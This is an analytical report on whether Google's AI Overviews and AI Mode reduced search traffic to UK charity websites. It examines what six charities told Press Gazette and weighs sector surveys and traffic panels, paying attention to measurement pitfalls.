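# Google's AI Answers and the Fall in Charity Website Traffic

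## How Google's AI answers work and why charities depend on search

In *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*, a 17 August article in the trade publication Press Gazette, McPhee (2026) reported that six UK charities had lost website traffic over the previous twelve months. She connected the losses with AI Overviews. Google shows these AI-written summaries, with links to sources, on its results page for some searches.

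A conventional search engine copies web pages into an index, ranks the pages that match a query and shows a list of links. Website owners allow the copying because the links bring them readers. McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, describe this exchange as a social contract that lasted 30 years, and complain that in AI answers the links have become "a kind of optional extra". When a charity wrote a page about leukaemia, Google used to send it people who wanted to know about the disease. With an AI Overview, Google still uses the page, but readers may learn enough from the summary that they don't visit the charity's site.

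In McPhee's example, a Google search for "what to do when I get blood cancer" produced a summary of about 270 words. Much of the information came from the website of the charity Blood Cancer UK, but the charity's main link was so far down the page that readers had to scroll to see it.

### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google's systems first determine whether to show a summary. *AI features and your website*, Google's guide for site owners, says that Overviews appear only when they are "additive to classic Search" and that they often do not appear. *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google's help page for the public, gives the example of someone who wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources. Outsiders cannot use either description to tell whether a particular search will produce a summary, though a question from someone just diagnosed with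 cancer fits the second one well. Searchers cannot turn the feature off, but they can select a "Web" filter after each search to see only text links.

The next step is retrieval. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the process from a document that Google published in November 2026. Google takes the ranked results for the query, checks that they are relevant, and passes snippets from those pages to a Gemini model. (Gemini is Google's family of large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in training.) The model may then run related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Google's current guide for site owners gives the example of "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which might lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Similarly,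 a question about blood cancer could lead to searches for treatments, symptoms and sources of support. A charity's page can therefore contribute to an answer by ranking for a related search that the user never typed, and so can a page from any other site.

The model then writes the summary from the web pages the searches found, which it cites, rather than relying only on what it learned in training. This is called grounding, and it makes it possible to update an answer when the web changes. The model can still misstate a page or accurately summarize a bad one. Google warns that Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

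Last, Google attaches links to pages that support the text. These can be small icons within a sentence, grouped cards or a carousel that the reader expands. According to the document Schwartz quotes, Google chooses which links to show by balancing relevance and quality against the need for a clear layout on phones and desktops and for diverse sources. A page that helped inform the summary is therefore not guaranteed a prominent link.

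The qualities that put a charity's leukaemia page near the top of Google's results also make it a likely source for the AI summary that now sits above them, which is awkward for charities that have always done well in search. Google says its AI features use the same core ranking systems as the list of links. To qualify as a supporting link, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet. Google now adds that the site must also be included in AI features in Search Console, its reporting tool for website owners. Outsiders cannot fully check this account because they can see only the finished Overview and its sources, not the steps in between.

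### AI Mode, chatbots and the dates

AI Mode is Google's conversational search, which replies with AI-written text instead of the usual list of results. Budaraju (2025), in *Introducing AI Mode in the UK*, presented it as a tool for long, many-sided questions and follow-ups, and said that early users were typing queries two or three times the usual length. It also uses query fan-out, and it shows ordinary web results when Google's systems have too little confidence in an AI answer. An Overview still has the usual list of results beneath it. Engadget's *Google Search's AI Mode is rolling out in the UK* described AI Mode's replies as more conversational, with fewer links to other pages. The two features may also run on different models, so the same question can produce different answers and links.

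ChatGPT is a chatbot made by OpenAI, a separate company from Google. Charity Digital's *How to maximise website traffic from AI searches* covers it alongside Google's features because it also gives people answers where they once got a list of links. Someone can ask ChatGPT a health question without opening a Google results page. A charity can see that fewer people are visiting its website, but not whether an Overview, AI Mode or ChatGPT answered their questions.

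Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, according to PPC Land's *Blood Cancer UK loses 53% of leukaemia page views* (2026), and in the UK that summer, according to Engadget. AI Mode opened to all US users in May 2025 and began rolling out in the UK on 28 July 2025, the date of Budaraju's announcement.

Google then changed the results page several times in 2026. On 27 January, it made Gemini 3 the default model for Overviews worldwide and let users ask a follow-up question from an Overview, according to PPC Land's *Google's AI Overviews upgrade* (2026). The follow-up takes the user into AI Mode and away from the list of links. Google described the result as "one fluid experience" in *Just ask anything*.

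In May Google went further and redesigned the search box. The new box expands for longer questions and accepts pictures, videos and files, according to GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026). VentureBeat's *Google just redesigned the search box* reported that Google was also merging Overviews and AI Mode into a single flow, so users no longer had to choose between a traditional results page and an AI one. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, said that a query will sometimes open an interactive AI interface instead of the usual list of results.

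Google made two more changes in the autumn. On 15 October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources. In practice, Google moved the links within the text higher up and expanded the carousels that highlight a user's preferred sources, according to *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026). On 12 November, Google made a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest Overview questions, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026).

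The six charities described a fall in traffic over the twelve months to August 2026. British users had already had AI Overviews for about a year when that period began, so the charities were not comparing traffic before and after AI answers arrived. The changes during those twelve months were the spread of AI Mode, which had reached the UK only weeks before they began, along with the January and May redesigns and any growth in how often Overviews appeared. The more prominent links of October came too late to affect the August figures.

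### Why health charities depend on search

Much of a health charity's website explains what a disease is, how doctors test for it and what the treatments do. People look for these pages because they often receive a diagnosis or test result with little explanation. The British Liver Trust, for instance, hears from people who receive liver blood test results without an explanation of the numbers and then search online for one. Kate Keightley of Blood Cancer UK told McPhee that some people who search for blood cancers have just been diagnosed, while others have frightening symptoms or want to understand a relative's treatment. For a rare disease, a charity may be the country's main authority. Melanoma Focus, for example, produces the UK national guidelines on uveal melanoma, a rare eye cancer.

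The British Liver Trust and Melanoma Focus examples come from *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, by the Patient Information Forum (PIF), a UK membership body for people who work in health information. PIF compiled the document with the charities Marie Curie and Macmillan Cancer Support after a meeting of 70 health organisations in March 2025. Research for PIF by the polling company Ipsos, cited in the document, found that half of people use Google to search for health information, about as many as use the NHS website. The NHS signposts only 1 in 10 people to patient support groups, and the "vast majority" of those who reach the groups find them through independent search.

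If those numbers are roughly right, most patients find a charity by searching for their disease online, rather than hearing about it from a doctor or nurse, as many people would assume. The percentages warrant some caution because Patient Information Forum cites them without a sample size or the wording of the questions, in a document that asks Google to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK. "Independent search" may also cover more than Google. Still, it is easy to believe that charities depend on Google, given how many people start there.

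People who find a charity's services through a search usually do so on a page they opened for some other reason. Suppose a man searches for the symptoms of myeloma, a blood cancer, because his mother has just been diagnosed. He opens a charity's page about the symptoms and sees a helpline number and a link to a forum where other families share their experiences. He had not searched for either and may not have known that they existed. He might ring the helpline that evening, or sign up for a newsletter and receive an appeal for money some months later.

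An AI Overview can answer a searcher's original question without showing the related information a charity's page would offer. Patient Information Forum gives the example of someone searching "what are the causes of MASLD", a liver disease in which fat builds up. The AI answer is unlikely to include a side link on what to do if you are worried. According to PPC Land, people who don't click through to the charity's site also miss its newsletter sign-up and donation prompt.

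Some charities don't see a web page mainly as a way into their other services. Lee Batchelor of the Mental Health Foundation told McPhee that if someone finds trusted information that helps them without visiting the charity's website, "that's still a positive outcome". On that view, an accurate summary does part of the charity's work for free, and the harm is that readers may miss help they needed beyond the facts.

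Most donations do not come through search. PPC Land points out that people reach fundraising pages through campaigns, emails, paid advertising and direct visits, while they reach information pages through search. It argues that a fall in search visits will therefore reduce the supply of future donors before it reduces this year's income. That is plausible, since the man in the example became a potential donor through an information page, but PPC Land offers no donor records to support it. A lost visit also does not always mean a lost call or gift, because most readers of a symptoms page would never have called or donated.

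### How to count a visit

Reports of falling traffic use several measures, and the same event can look much larger by one than by another. An impression is one appearance of a site's link on a results page, whether or not anyone clicks it. An organic click is a click on an unpaid link from the results page to an outside website. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions.

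In a hypothetical example, a charity's leukaemia page gets 10,000 impressions and 400 organic clicks in a month, a click-through rate of 4%. A year later, monthly clicks have dropped to 240. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | Impressions | Organic clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Second year, if summaries satisfy some searchers | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% |
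| Second year, if fewer people see the link | 6,000 | 240 | 4% |

The charity has lost 40% of its clicks in both the middle and bottom rows. In the middle row, people still search and Google still shows them the link, but fewer of them open it, as you would expect with an AI Overview. In the bottom row, the link appears less often. People may have moved to ChatGPT, the page may have slipped down Google's rankings, or interest in the subject may have waned. Real data will usually mix the two patterns, but a charity that reports only its clicks, and not how often its link appeared, leaves out the best clue to the cause.

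A zero-click search is one after which the user opens no outside website. Many of the searchers behind the 9,600 impressions without a click in the first year will have clicked on another site's link, so those impressions were not all zero-click searches.

Google counts clicks through to a website, and the website's own analytics measure what readers do once they arrive. A session is one visit to the site, which may include several page views, each counted when a page loads. Suppose the 400 visitors from search in the first year looked at an average of 1.5 pages each, for a total of 600 page views. If the 240 who still come a year later are more determined and look at two pages each, they generate 480. Clicks have then fallen by 40%, but page views from search have fallen by only 20%. If the site also gets a steady 600 sessions a month from emails, advertisements and people who type in the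 address, total sessions fall from 1,000 to 840, a drop of 16%.

The charities in the Press Gazette article used different measures. Blood Cancer UK gave page views for individual pages, The Brain Tumour Charity gave a figure for total web traffic, and Save the Children referred to clicks and impressions.

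## What six UK charities reported

McPhee's evidence is what charities told her about their own websites. All of them reported a significant fall in traffic over the previous twelve months, but only Blood Cancer UK and The Brain Tumour Charity said how large it was.

| Charity | Who spoke | What they reported about traffic | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Cancer UK | Kate Keightley, associate director | Page views down 17% to 53% on disease pages and roughly stable on the general hub | Past 12 months, no exact dates |
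| The Brain Tumour Charity | Russ Peach, website officer | Web traffic down about 27% | Past 12 months, no exact dates |
| Save the Children | Ruby Harrison-Stock, senior digital experience manager | Clicks and impressions down, no figure | July 2026 against July 2025 |
| Mental Health Foundation | Lee Batchelor, head of marketing and content | A significant fall, no figure | Past 12 months |
| Mind | Unnamed | A significant fall, no figure | Past 12 months |
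| "Cancer UK" | Nobody | A significant fall, no figure | Past 12 months |

It's unclear which charity "Cancer UK" is. The obvious candidate is Cancer Research UK, whose income was £735 million in the year to March 2025, according to its Charity Commission register entry, *CANCER RESEARCH UK*. But Open Charities' *CANCER RESEARCH UK* lists only one other name for it, "Cancer Research United Kingdom". There is also a small charity called Cancer UK-Salone, listed in the Fundraising Regulator's *CANCER UK-SALONE*, but it seems an unlikely choice for an article about Google traffic.

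"Cancer UK" could also be a slip for Blood Cancer UK. McPhee lists Cancer UK, Mind and three other charities, then quotes Blood Cancer UK followed by the other four in the same order. But she writes that the five "also" reported falls just after mentioning Blood Cancer UK, which suggests that it is a separate charity. McPhee never gives a total. The count of six comes from adding Blood Cancer UK to her list, as PPC Land did, and if the name is a slip there were only five charities. This makes little difference, since "Cancer UK" supplied neither a figure nor a quotation.

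Mind's only number was about chatbots, and McPhee misreported it. She wrote that 60% of people are turning to chatbots for mental health support. The number comes from a survey Mind published in July, in *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026). Among people who had used a chatbot for their mental health in the previous year, 60% had used one instead of formal support such as NHS talking therapies. About one in five people had used a chatbot for their mental health, according to Patient Information Forum's *Mind publishes new resources on impact of AI on mental health*, so about 12% of all people had used one instead of formal support. The survey did not measure visits to Mind's website.

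### Blood Cancer UK's disease pages

Keightley's evidence is the most useful in the article because she gave McPhee the change in page views for individual pages. The descriptions in this table are based on Blood Cancer UK's *Blood cancer types*.

| Page | What the condition is | Change in page views |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | Cancer affecting blood cells in the bone marrow, usually white cells | −53% |
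| MGUS (monoclonal gammopathy of undetermined significance) | Abnormal plasma cells, a type of white blood cell; not a cancer, though in very rare cases it becomes one | −45% |
| Myeloma | Cancer of the plasma cells | −32% |
| Lymphoma | Cancer of white blood cells called lymphocytes | −28% |
| AML (acute myeloid leukaemia) | A fast-growing type of leukaemia | −20% |
| MDS (myelodysplastic syndromes) | Blood cancers in which the bone marrow makes faulty blood cells | −20% |
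| MPN (myeloproliferative neoplasms) | A group of blood cancers; in some, the body makes too many red cells or platelets | −17% |
| General blood cancer hub | Covers blood cancer as a whole | Roughly stable |

Keightley concluded that the losses were concentrated in the "narrow, factual searches AI Overviews are built to answer directly". Searches for MGUS could be an example. Someone who sees the term in a hospital letter may mainly want to know whether it is cancer. A summary can answer that in a sentence, which gives them less reason to open the charity's page.

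The hub strengthens her case because it works as an informal comparison group. It is on the same website as the disease pages and covers the same subject, so its views should also have fallen if the public had lost interest in blood cancer, Google had demoted the whole site, or the charity had changed how it counts visitors. Keightley used the hub's stable views to argue against a broader loss of interest, and she is probably right about that.

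But the hub is exposed to AI Overviews too. The charity's general page about blood cancer, presumably the hub Keightley meant, covers types, causes, symptoms and treatments, most of which Google could summarise as easily as a page on myeloma. The hub may also get more of its readers from the charity's homepage, emails and campaigns, so its views could hold steady even while the whole site was losing readers from Google. To rule this out, Keightley would have needed to break down each page's views by where the readers came from, which she did not do.

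The order of the losses doesn't fit her explanation well either. Blood Cancer UK's *Leukaemia* page fell most, though it is a broad introduction that directs readers to more detailed pages about types of the disease, such as AML. If narrow pages lose the most traffic, the AML page should have lost more than the leukaemia page, but it lost 20% and the leukaemia page lost 53%. The MPN page, on a much less familiar group of diseases, lost the least.

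The explanation fits the numbers better if "narrow" is changed to "simple". Many people who search for leukaemia may want to know roughly what it is, and a summary is enough for them. Someone diagnosed with AML probably wants more than a few paragraphs and will still click. This version also attributes the fall in traffic to AI Overviews, but it was devised after seeing the numbers, so the better fit is unsurprising, and seven pages are too few to settle whether it is right. Keightley also didn't report where her pages ranked in Google's results, and a leukaemia page that had slipped a few places could have lost many readers even without AI Overviews.

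She also gave percentages without counts, so a 53% fall could mean 500 lost views or 50,000. The charity's accounts indicate the scale, but only for its health information as a whole. Blood Cancer UK's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) records that 1.6 million people viewed that information online, up from 1.1 million two years earlier in the charity's *An Important Step on the Road to Beating Blood Cancer* (2023). The recent losses therefore followed a rise of about 45%. British users could see AI Overviews for at least six months of the year in which the charity had 1.6 million readers.

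Part of that high level may have been temporary. The launch of the charity's Blood Cancer Action Plan, a campaign about the UK's poor survival rates, "brought record website visits" in 2024–25. If the launch fell within the year that Keightley used as her baseline, the following year would look worse. This probably doesn't explain much of the pattern, though, because the publicity would have raised visits to the general hub at least as much as visits to the page on MGUS.

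Blood Cancer UK could fill in some of these gaps. Its *Data & Insights* page lists one dashboard for visitors from organic search and another for views of its health information. The Migraine Trust (2026), which was not in McPhee's article, published both a count and a percentage for its information pages, which received 1.6 million views, down 11%. That is a loss of roughly 200,000 views in a year. The Migraine Trust also attributed part of the fall to people relying on AI Overviews, but offered no more proof of this than Blood Cancer UK did.

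### The Brain Tumour Charity's 27%

Peach's figure covers the whole website, and "web traffic" could mean sessions, page views or individual visitors. Unlike Keightley, he said roughly which traffic had fallen. The drop was mostly in support and information pages that people reach through unpaid search, while campaign-driven fundraising, and with it donations, held up.

This suggests that the charity lost its readers at the search stage. The losses on the affected pages were also probably larger than 27%. If those pages had supplied 60% of the site's traffic and everything else stayed level, they would have had to lose 45% of their visits to bring the total down by 27%. That loss would be close to those on the harder-hit pages at Blood Cancer UK, although Peach did not give the pages' actual share of traffic.

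His split can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from other changes that affect search visitors. Lower rankings, or patients asking ChatGPT instead of Google, would also reduce traffic to the information pages but not to the campaigns.

### Save the Children's objection

Harrison-Stock told McPhee that AI Overviews and tools like ChatGPT had "fundamentally changed search behaviour". But she doubted that anyone could isolate AI "as a single cause of any traffic decline", because people's search habits, Google's algorithms and the platforms were all changing at once. No one else in the article raised this problem, which applies to all its figures.

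In her own data, for example, Save the Children's impressions fell along with its clicks. Summaries that only stop people from clicking would not explain the fall in impressions. Google includes appearances in AI features in a site's overall impressions, according to its *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Save the Children was appearing in more AI Overviews than a year before, so its impressions should have risen, other things being equal.

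Lower rankings or declining interest in the charity's subjects could explain the fall. AI could also explain it, because people who ask ChatGPT, or who move from an Overview into AI Mode, may never load the list of links where the charity would have appeared.

The impressions may instead have fallen because Google had been counting them wrongly. From 13 May 2025 to 27 April 2026, a logging error affected impressions in Search Console but not clicks, according to Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console*. The error made the counts too high, according to Search Engine Land's *Google is fixing a Search Console bug that inflated impression counts*. John Mueller of Google confirmed that the company would not correct the old data, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Fixed The 50 Week Data Logging Issue* (2026) reported. If Save the Children took its numbers from Search Console,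 as the words "clicks and impressions" suggest, it was comparing an inflated count for July 2025 with a July 2026 count unaffected by the error.

It is hard to tell how much difference this made. Search Engine Roundtable also quoted Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, who checked several accounts after the fix and saw no change in their impressions.

A second change to the counts came in September 2025, when Google removed a setting that let users load 100 results on one page. Automated tools that track rankings had been using it, and their page loads may have added impressions for links that no person saw. After the removal, impressions fell at 87.7% of the 319 websites in an analysis that Goodwin reported in *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100*.

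These problems can also hide an effect of AI. In the earlier example, clicks to the charity's leukaemia page fell from 400 to 240 while its true impressions stayed at 10,000, so its click-through rate fell by 40%, from 4% to 2.4%. If Google had overcounted the first year's impressions and reported 12,500, that year's rate would appear to be 3.2%, and the drop would look like only 25%. The charity would also see its impressions fall, and might decide that AI answers weren't the main problem, when in this example they accounted for the entire loss.

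Save the Children's fall in clicks is more reliable evidence, because the logging error did not affect clicks. Harrison-Stock compared the fall with an industry trend of "up to 60%" of searches ending without a click, but gave no figure for the charity itself.

### What one search and one year can show

McPhee's example search, "what to do when I get blood cancer", produced the 270-word summary described earlier, with Blood Cancer UK's main link far below it. This one search shows that Google sometimes uses a charity's information in a summary and pushes the charity's link out of sight, but not how often this happens or how many readers charities lose as a result. Another person might get a different page for the same words, and McPhee did not report how many people search for them.

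The example also doesn't fit well with Keightley's figures. It is a broad question about what to do, and the closest match among her listed pages is the general hub, where views barely changed. Perhaps few people search for those words, or enough of them scroll down to the link anyway, or the hub may depend little on Google. But the article doesn't include an Overview for leukaemia or MGUS, the two pages with the largest losses.

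McPhee does not explain how she chose the charities, or whether she heard from any whose traffic had held steady. Her selection matters because some sites gain traffic even in a bad year. Downs and Cohen (2026), in *The Impact of AI Overviews in the Cultural Sector*, compared search traffic at the same 100 UK cultural organisations in January to July of 2025 and 2026. Traffic fell at 79 and rose at 21. They traced several of the rises to a relaunched website or a single standout event, and a fall at one site can also have a cause specific to that site.

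The news can also distort a year's figures. Visits to Cancer Research UK's cancer information rose by 33% in the 24 hours after King Charles's message about his own cancer in December 2025 (Henderson, 2026, *Cancer Research UK saw 'stark' increase in visits*). On 5 December, the charity had launched an online tool for checking which cancer screening people can have. Most of the tool's first 100,000 or so visitors came after the King spoke (Henrys, *Tens of thousands visit cancer research website after King's message*). If the charity compares December 2026 with December 2025, it may well find a fall unrelated to Google.

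Even a charity with perfect records of its own site would have struggled to give McPhee a better answer, because Google did not supply the most important number, the clicks from its AI features. In June 2026 Google began to offer some site owners a report on how often their pages appeared in those features. By late August it had extended the report to many more sites, but the report still had no data on clicks or search terms, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. A charity could therefore learn that Google had shown its leukaemia page in an Overview, but not whether anyone had clicked on it there.

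The charities had to guess which of a year's many changes had lost them readers. One website owner avoided this problem by opting out of Google's AI features altogether and watching what happened to the site's clicks. The features had been supplying an estimated 21% of them (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*), and the site's regular listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out. This is only one site, but its owner knew what the change was and chose when to make it.

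## What surveys and traffic panels show across the charity sector

Many UK health organisations had lost website traffic by late 2025, but the falls they most often reported were smaller than the 27% at The Brain Tumour Charity. Results for other kinds of charity range from steep losses to continued growth. The evidence comes from surveys, in which organisations report changes in their traffic, and panels, which track the same websites over time. Neither can prove that AI Overviews caused a fall, but both can help show whether McPhee's charities were unusual.

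### What health organisations reported

In March 2025, seven months after Google's AI Overviews reached the UK, 70 organisations, including charities and NHS bodies, met online to discuss them. About half reported a fall in traffic, according to Patient Information Forum, and 70% of those, or roughly 25 organisations, blamed AI Overviews.

PIF then surveyed its members between August and October 2025 and received 62 replies. More than 6 in 10 said their website sessions had dropped since the launch of AI Overviews, according to Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* (2025). Among those with a drop, the most common answer was a decrease of 11% to 25%. The Brain Tumour Charity's 27% drop is just above that range. Blood Cancer UK's losses of up to 53% were on individual pages, so they can't be compared with answers about whole sites.

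The share reporting a fall in traffic rose from half in March to more than 6 in 10 in the autumn, but this may not mean the problem spread. The two groups were different, and a difference that small could easily come from who happened to answer.

Both figures probably overstate how common the losses were, because organisations that have lost traffic have more reason to attend a meeting about AI Overviews or fill in a survey about them. Suppose, for example, that a membership body has 200 members and 80 of them, or 40%, have lost traffic. If half of those 80 reply to its survey but only a fifth of the other 120 do, the body will get 64 replies, and 40 of them, or 63%, will report a fall.

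The organisations' reports of a fall in traffic deserve more weight than their explanations for it. A charity can look up its sessions in its own analytics, but it can't easily separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, as Ruby Harrison-Stock of Save the Children pointed out. People at a meeting about AI Overviews were also likely to think of them as an explanation. Bupa, a private healthcare company that contributed to the roundtable report, described its own fall in traffic as "directly correlated" with the launch. That is a reason to suspect AI Overviews, but anything else that changed in the same months would correlate too. PIF also had an interest in this explanation, since it was asking Google to suspend the summaries on health topics.

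### Rising impressions and falling clicks

Google's counts of impressions and clicks give a better clue to the cause. In *How AI is reshaping search for health charities*, Mackereth and Foong charted these counts for ten health charities from April 2024 to June 2025. The charities were clients of Torchbox, the digital agency where Mackereth and Foong are search consultants. Average impressions rose while average clicks steadily declined. Click-through rates at several of the charities fell visibly after August 2024, when AI Overviews reached the UK.

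Google was showing the charities' links more often, but they were getting fewer clicks. This suggests that the cause was the results page rather than lost rankings. If the charities had dropped to the second page of results, or if people had lost interest or moved to ChatGPT, impressions would have fallen too.

A smaller slip in the rankings could still produce the same pattern, because a link that moves from second to seventh place on the same page keeps its impressions but loses many of its clicks. But Mackereth and Foong found the same trend in Torchbox's data from Ad Grants, a Google programme that gives eligible charities free search advertisements. Google places advertisements separately from its ranked links, so a charity's lower ranking would not explain why fewer people clicked on its advertisements, while an AI Overview could explain the fall in clicks on both.

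Mackereth and Foong attribute the rise in impressions to AI Overviews, which typically show more sources than traditional results, because Google counts those links in a site's impressions. The rise is therefore less informative than it looks, since a charity can gain impressions from searches in which its page used to rank too low for almost anyone to see.

The leukaemia page in the earlier example had 10,000 impressions and 400 clicks a month. Suppose clicks on its ordinary link fall to 300, while Google begins to cite the page in Overviews for other searches, adding 4,000 impressions and 40 clicks. The page now has 14,000 impressions and 340 clicks. Its click-through rate has fallen by 39%, from 4% to 2.4%, but it has lost only 15% of its clicks. The added impressions could also hide worse rankings. If the ordinary link's impressions had dropped to 8,000, the page's total would still have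 risen to 12,000.

Clicks are therefore the safer measure of the loss, but Mackereth and Foong do not say how many clicks the charities lost. Their data begins only four months before the UK launch, so they can compare only April to June across two years. The last seven weeks of their data also fall within the period when Google was overcounting impressions.

AI tools sent the charities few visitors. For a sample of Torchbox's health clients, average monthly sessions from tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini grew from around 50 in July 2024 to just over 650 in May 2025, then dropped to about 500 in June. These figures don't include people who read about a charity in a chatbot's answer but never visited its site.

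### Museums and theatres

The largest UK panel with data from 2026 covers culture rather than health. Downs and Cohen, of the consultancy One Further, found that search traffic to the 100 cultural organisations in their panel was 18% lower in January to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Because 79 of the 100 lost traffic, something must have affected most of them at once, whether AI Overviews, another change at Google or a change in how the data was produced.

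Many of the 100 organisations are charities, including theatres, orchestras and museums, but the list also includes The O2, a commercial arena. Downs and Cohen drew them from organisations that Arts Council England funds regularly, museums funded by the government's culture department and other well-known institutions. More importantly, even the charities among them use their websites differently from Blood Cancer UK. Someone who looks up a theatre often wants to buy a ticket, and an AI summary can't replace the booking page.

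The first edition of the study, which Downs and Chris Unitt produced in August 2025, found that visitor information, beginners' guides and glossaries had lost the most traffic, while event and exhibition pages had held up better. Most of the 2025 decline came after March, when Google expanded AI Overviews in the UK to more searches about entertainment, restaurants and travel. That timing makes AI Overviews a more convincing explanation than a steady decline over the year would have.

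The size of the loss depends heavily on the starting year. The first edition reported a 10% fall in January to July 2025, which came after a 30% rise in the same months of 2024. Together, the falls of 10% and 18% leave traffic about 26% below its 2024 level, but only about 4% below its 2023 level. If traffic in 2023 is set at 100, it rose to 130 in 2024, then fell to 117 in 2025 and about 96 in 2026. The early months of 2024 are a natural baseline because the UK did not yet have AI Overviews, but they were also unusually good months for these websites.

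Much of the 18% also reflects losses during 2025. Downs and Cohen found that traffic was already low at the start of 2026 and stayed roughly level. The year-on-year drop is therefore larger in January 2026 than in July, because January 2025 came before the March expansion and traffic had already fallen by July 2025. An organisation could report a large year-on-year loss in early 2026 even if it had stopped losing readers months before.

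All these numbers are estimates from Semrush, a search marketing tool, rather than counts from the organisations' own analytics. Such tools typically estimate traffic from the search terms a site ranks for, how many people search for them and the share of searchers who usually click at each position. The estimates therefore depend on an assumed click share, which AI Overviews may have changed. One Further says it has compared Semrush's estimates with Google Analytics, which records visits on the site itself, and found them "usually in the right ballpark".

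Google also cited these organisations more often, in about 16% of the AI Overviews relevant to them in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier. Downs and Cohen are unsure how reliable this data is, and they saw no sign that the extra citations brought in many more visitors.

### The study in which charities grew

In contrast, an October 2025 study by Tank, a digital marketing and PR agency, found that organic traffic to charity websites grew by 12.5% over the past year, after growing by 15% the year before. Those figures come from NonProfit PRO's *Charity Site Traffic Growth Slows by 2.5% as AI Search Rolls Out*, which reproduces Tank's press release. Only the IT sector had a smaller slowdown in growth. The study covered 800 organisations in 16 sectors, which would be about 50 charities if the sectors were equal in size.

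Charity Times' *AI’s impact on charities’ web traffic revealed* (2025) describes the same percentages as "average monthly organic growth". Tank presumably meant that average monthly traffic was 12.5% higher than the year before. The percentages can't be month-to-month growth, because traffic growing by 12.5% every month would quadruple in a year.

The 86% in PPC Land's *UK website traffic growth collapses 86% since Google AI search rollout* is the drop in the growth rate across all sectors in Tank's study, from 26.3% to 3.7%. Traffic was still growing. The 26.3% is itself doubtful as a figure for ordinary websites, because the number of internet users was rising by less than 3% a year. Tank may have chosen fast-growing organisations, or it may have used a tool that was adding search terms to its database, which would make nearly every site appear to grow. Its press release does not name the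 source of the data, but Tank probably relied on estimates, since it is unlikely to have had access to the private analytics of 800 organisations.

However, the number of the charities' pages that ranked in Google's top 100 results fell by 28.9%, more than in any other sector Tank measured. Tank suggests that traffic survived because people who want to donate, volunteer or check a cause need a trust that "AI-search can't replicate". A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone clicks on the 80th result, so a charity can lose many low-ranking pages without losing many readers. Some of the pages may also have kept their rankings. Tank published a month after Google removed the 100-results setting, and if Tank collected its data after the removal, its tool may have missed pages far down the list.

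### Non-profits outside the UK

M+R, an American agency that works for non-profits, collected data from 180 organizations for its 2026 Benchmarks study. Most are in the United States, with a few in Canada, Britain and Australia. Organic search accounted for 39% of their website visits in 2025, but those visits declined during the year. M+R attributes the decline to zero-click searches on Google and the growing use of chatbots.

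A month-by-month decline within a single year is weaker evidence than a comparison with the same months of the previous year. M+R describes an unusual surge of public support in 2025 for non-profits that faced cuts to federal funding. If the news sent many people searching for these organisations early in the year, search traffic would have declined later as the stories faded. M+R also warns readers not to compare its results with those in earlier editions, because the participants change each year.

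The steepest fall was in a smaller American panel. Uchida (2025), in *How will AI tools affect online giving?*, reported that organic search traffic to 24 non-profit websites was 35% lower in January to October 2025 than in the same months of 2024. One conservation organisation lost half of its search traffic. Blue State, the agency that carried out the study, blamed AI Overviews and chatbots for most of the fall. Comparing the same months avoids seasonal differences, but 2024 was an American election year, when some causes may have attracted more searches than usual. With only 24 sites, a few such causes could have noticeably changed the result.

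The decline looks much milder in data from 2026. The Brick Factory (2026), another American agency, used Google Analytics to compare organic search sessions at about 70 client sites in January to May 2026 with the same months of 2025. The median non-profit lost 6.2%, and total search traffic to the non-profits fell by only 2.2%. Traffic grew at about a third of them, almost always because their subject was in the news.

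This is hard to reconcile with M+R's results. If search traffic to The Brick Factory's non-profits had also fallen throughout 2025, early 2026 should have looked much worse than early 2025. The two agencies may have worked with different kinds of non-profit. M+R's participants include dozens of food banks, as well as large health charities such as the American Cancer Society. The Brick Factory does not identify its clients or say how many of the 70 are non-profits.

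### Why the results differ

The table sets the studies side by side. Tank's result is under Charity Times, which reported it, and Blue State's is under Uchida.

| Source | Websites | Period | Type of data | Search traffic, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Information Forum | 62 UK health organisations | Autumn 2025, compared with before AI Overviews | Organisations' own reports | Total sessions down at more than 6 in 10, most often by 11–25% |
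| Mackereth and Foong | 10 UK health charities | April 2024 to June 2025 | Google search data | Clicks down, no figure |
| Downs and Cohen | 100 UK cultural organisations | January to July, 2026 against 2025 | Estimates | Down 18% |
| Charity Times | Charities among 800 organisations | Year to 2025 | Probably estimates | Up 12.5% |
| M+R | 180 non-profits, mostly American | During 2025 | Participants' own data | Down over the year |
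| Uchida | 24 American non-profits | January to October, 2025 against 2024 | Website traffic data | Down 35% |
| The Brick Factory | Non-profits among about 70 client sites | January to May, 2026 against 2025 | Google Analytics | Median down 6.2% |

The type of organisation probably matters most. The best evidence comes from The Brick Factory, because it measured different kinds of client with the same tool over the same months. Its median trade association lost 44.4% of its search traffic, about seven times as much as its median non-profit. The agency describes the trade associations' sites as built around explaining topics and answering questions.

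A health charity's website fits that description better than a theatre's or a food bank's does. Searches about diseases are also very likely to produce an AI Overview. When Torchbox checked search terms relevant to the NHS website, around 70% of those about conditions, such as symptoms and treatments, triggered one. An average for all charities could therefore show little change even if health charities lost a large share of their readers.

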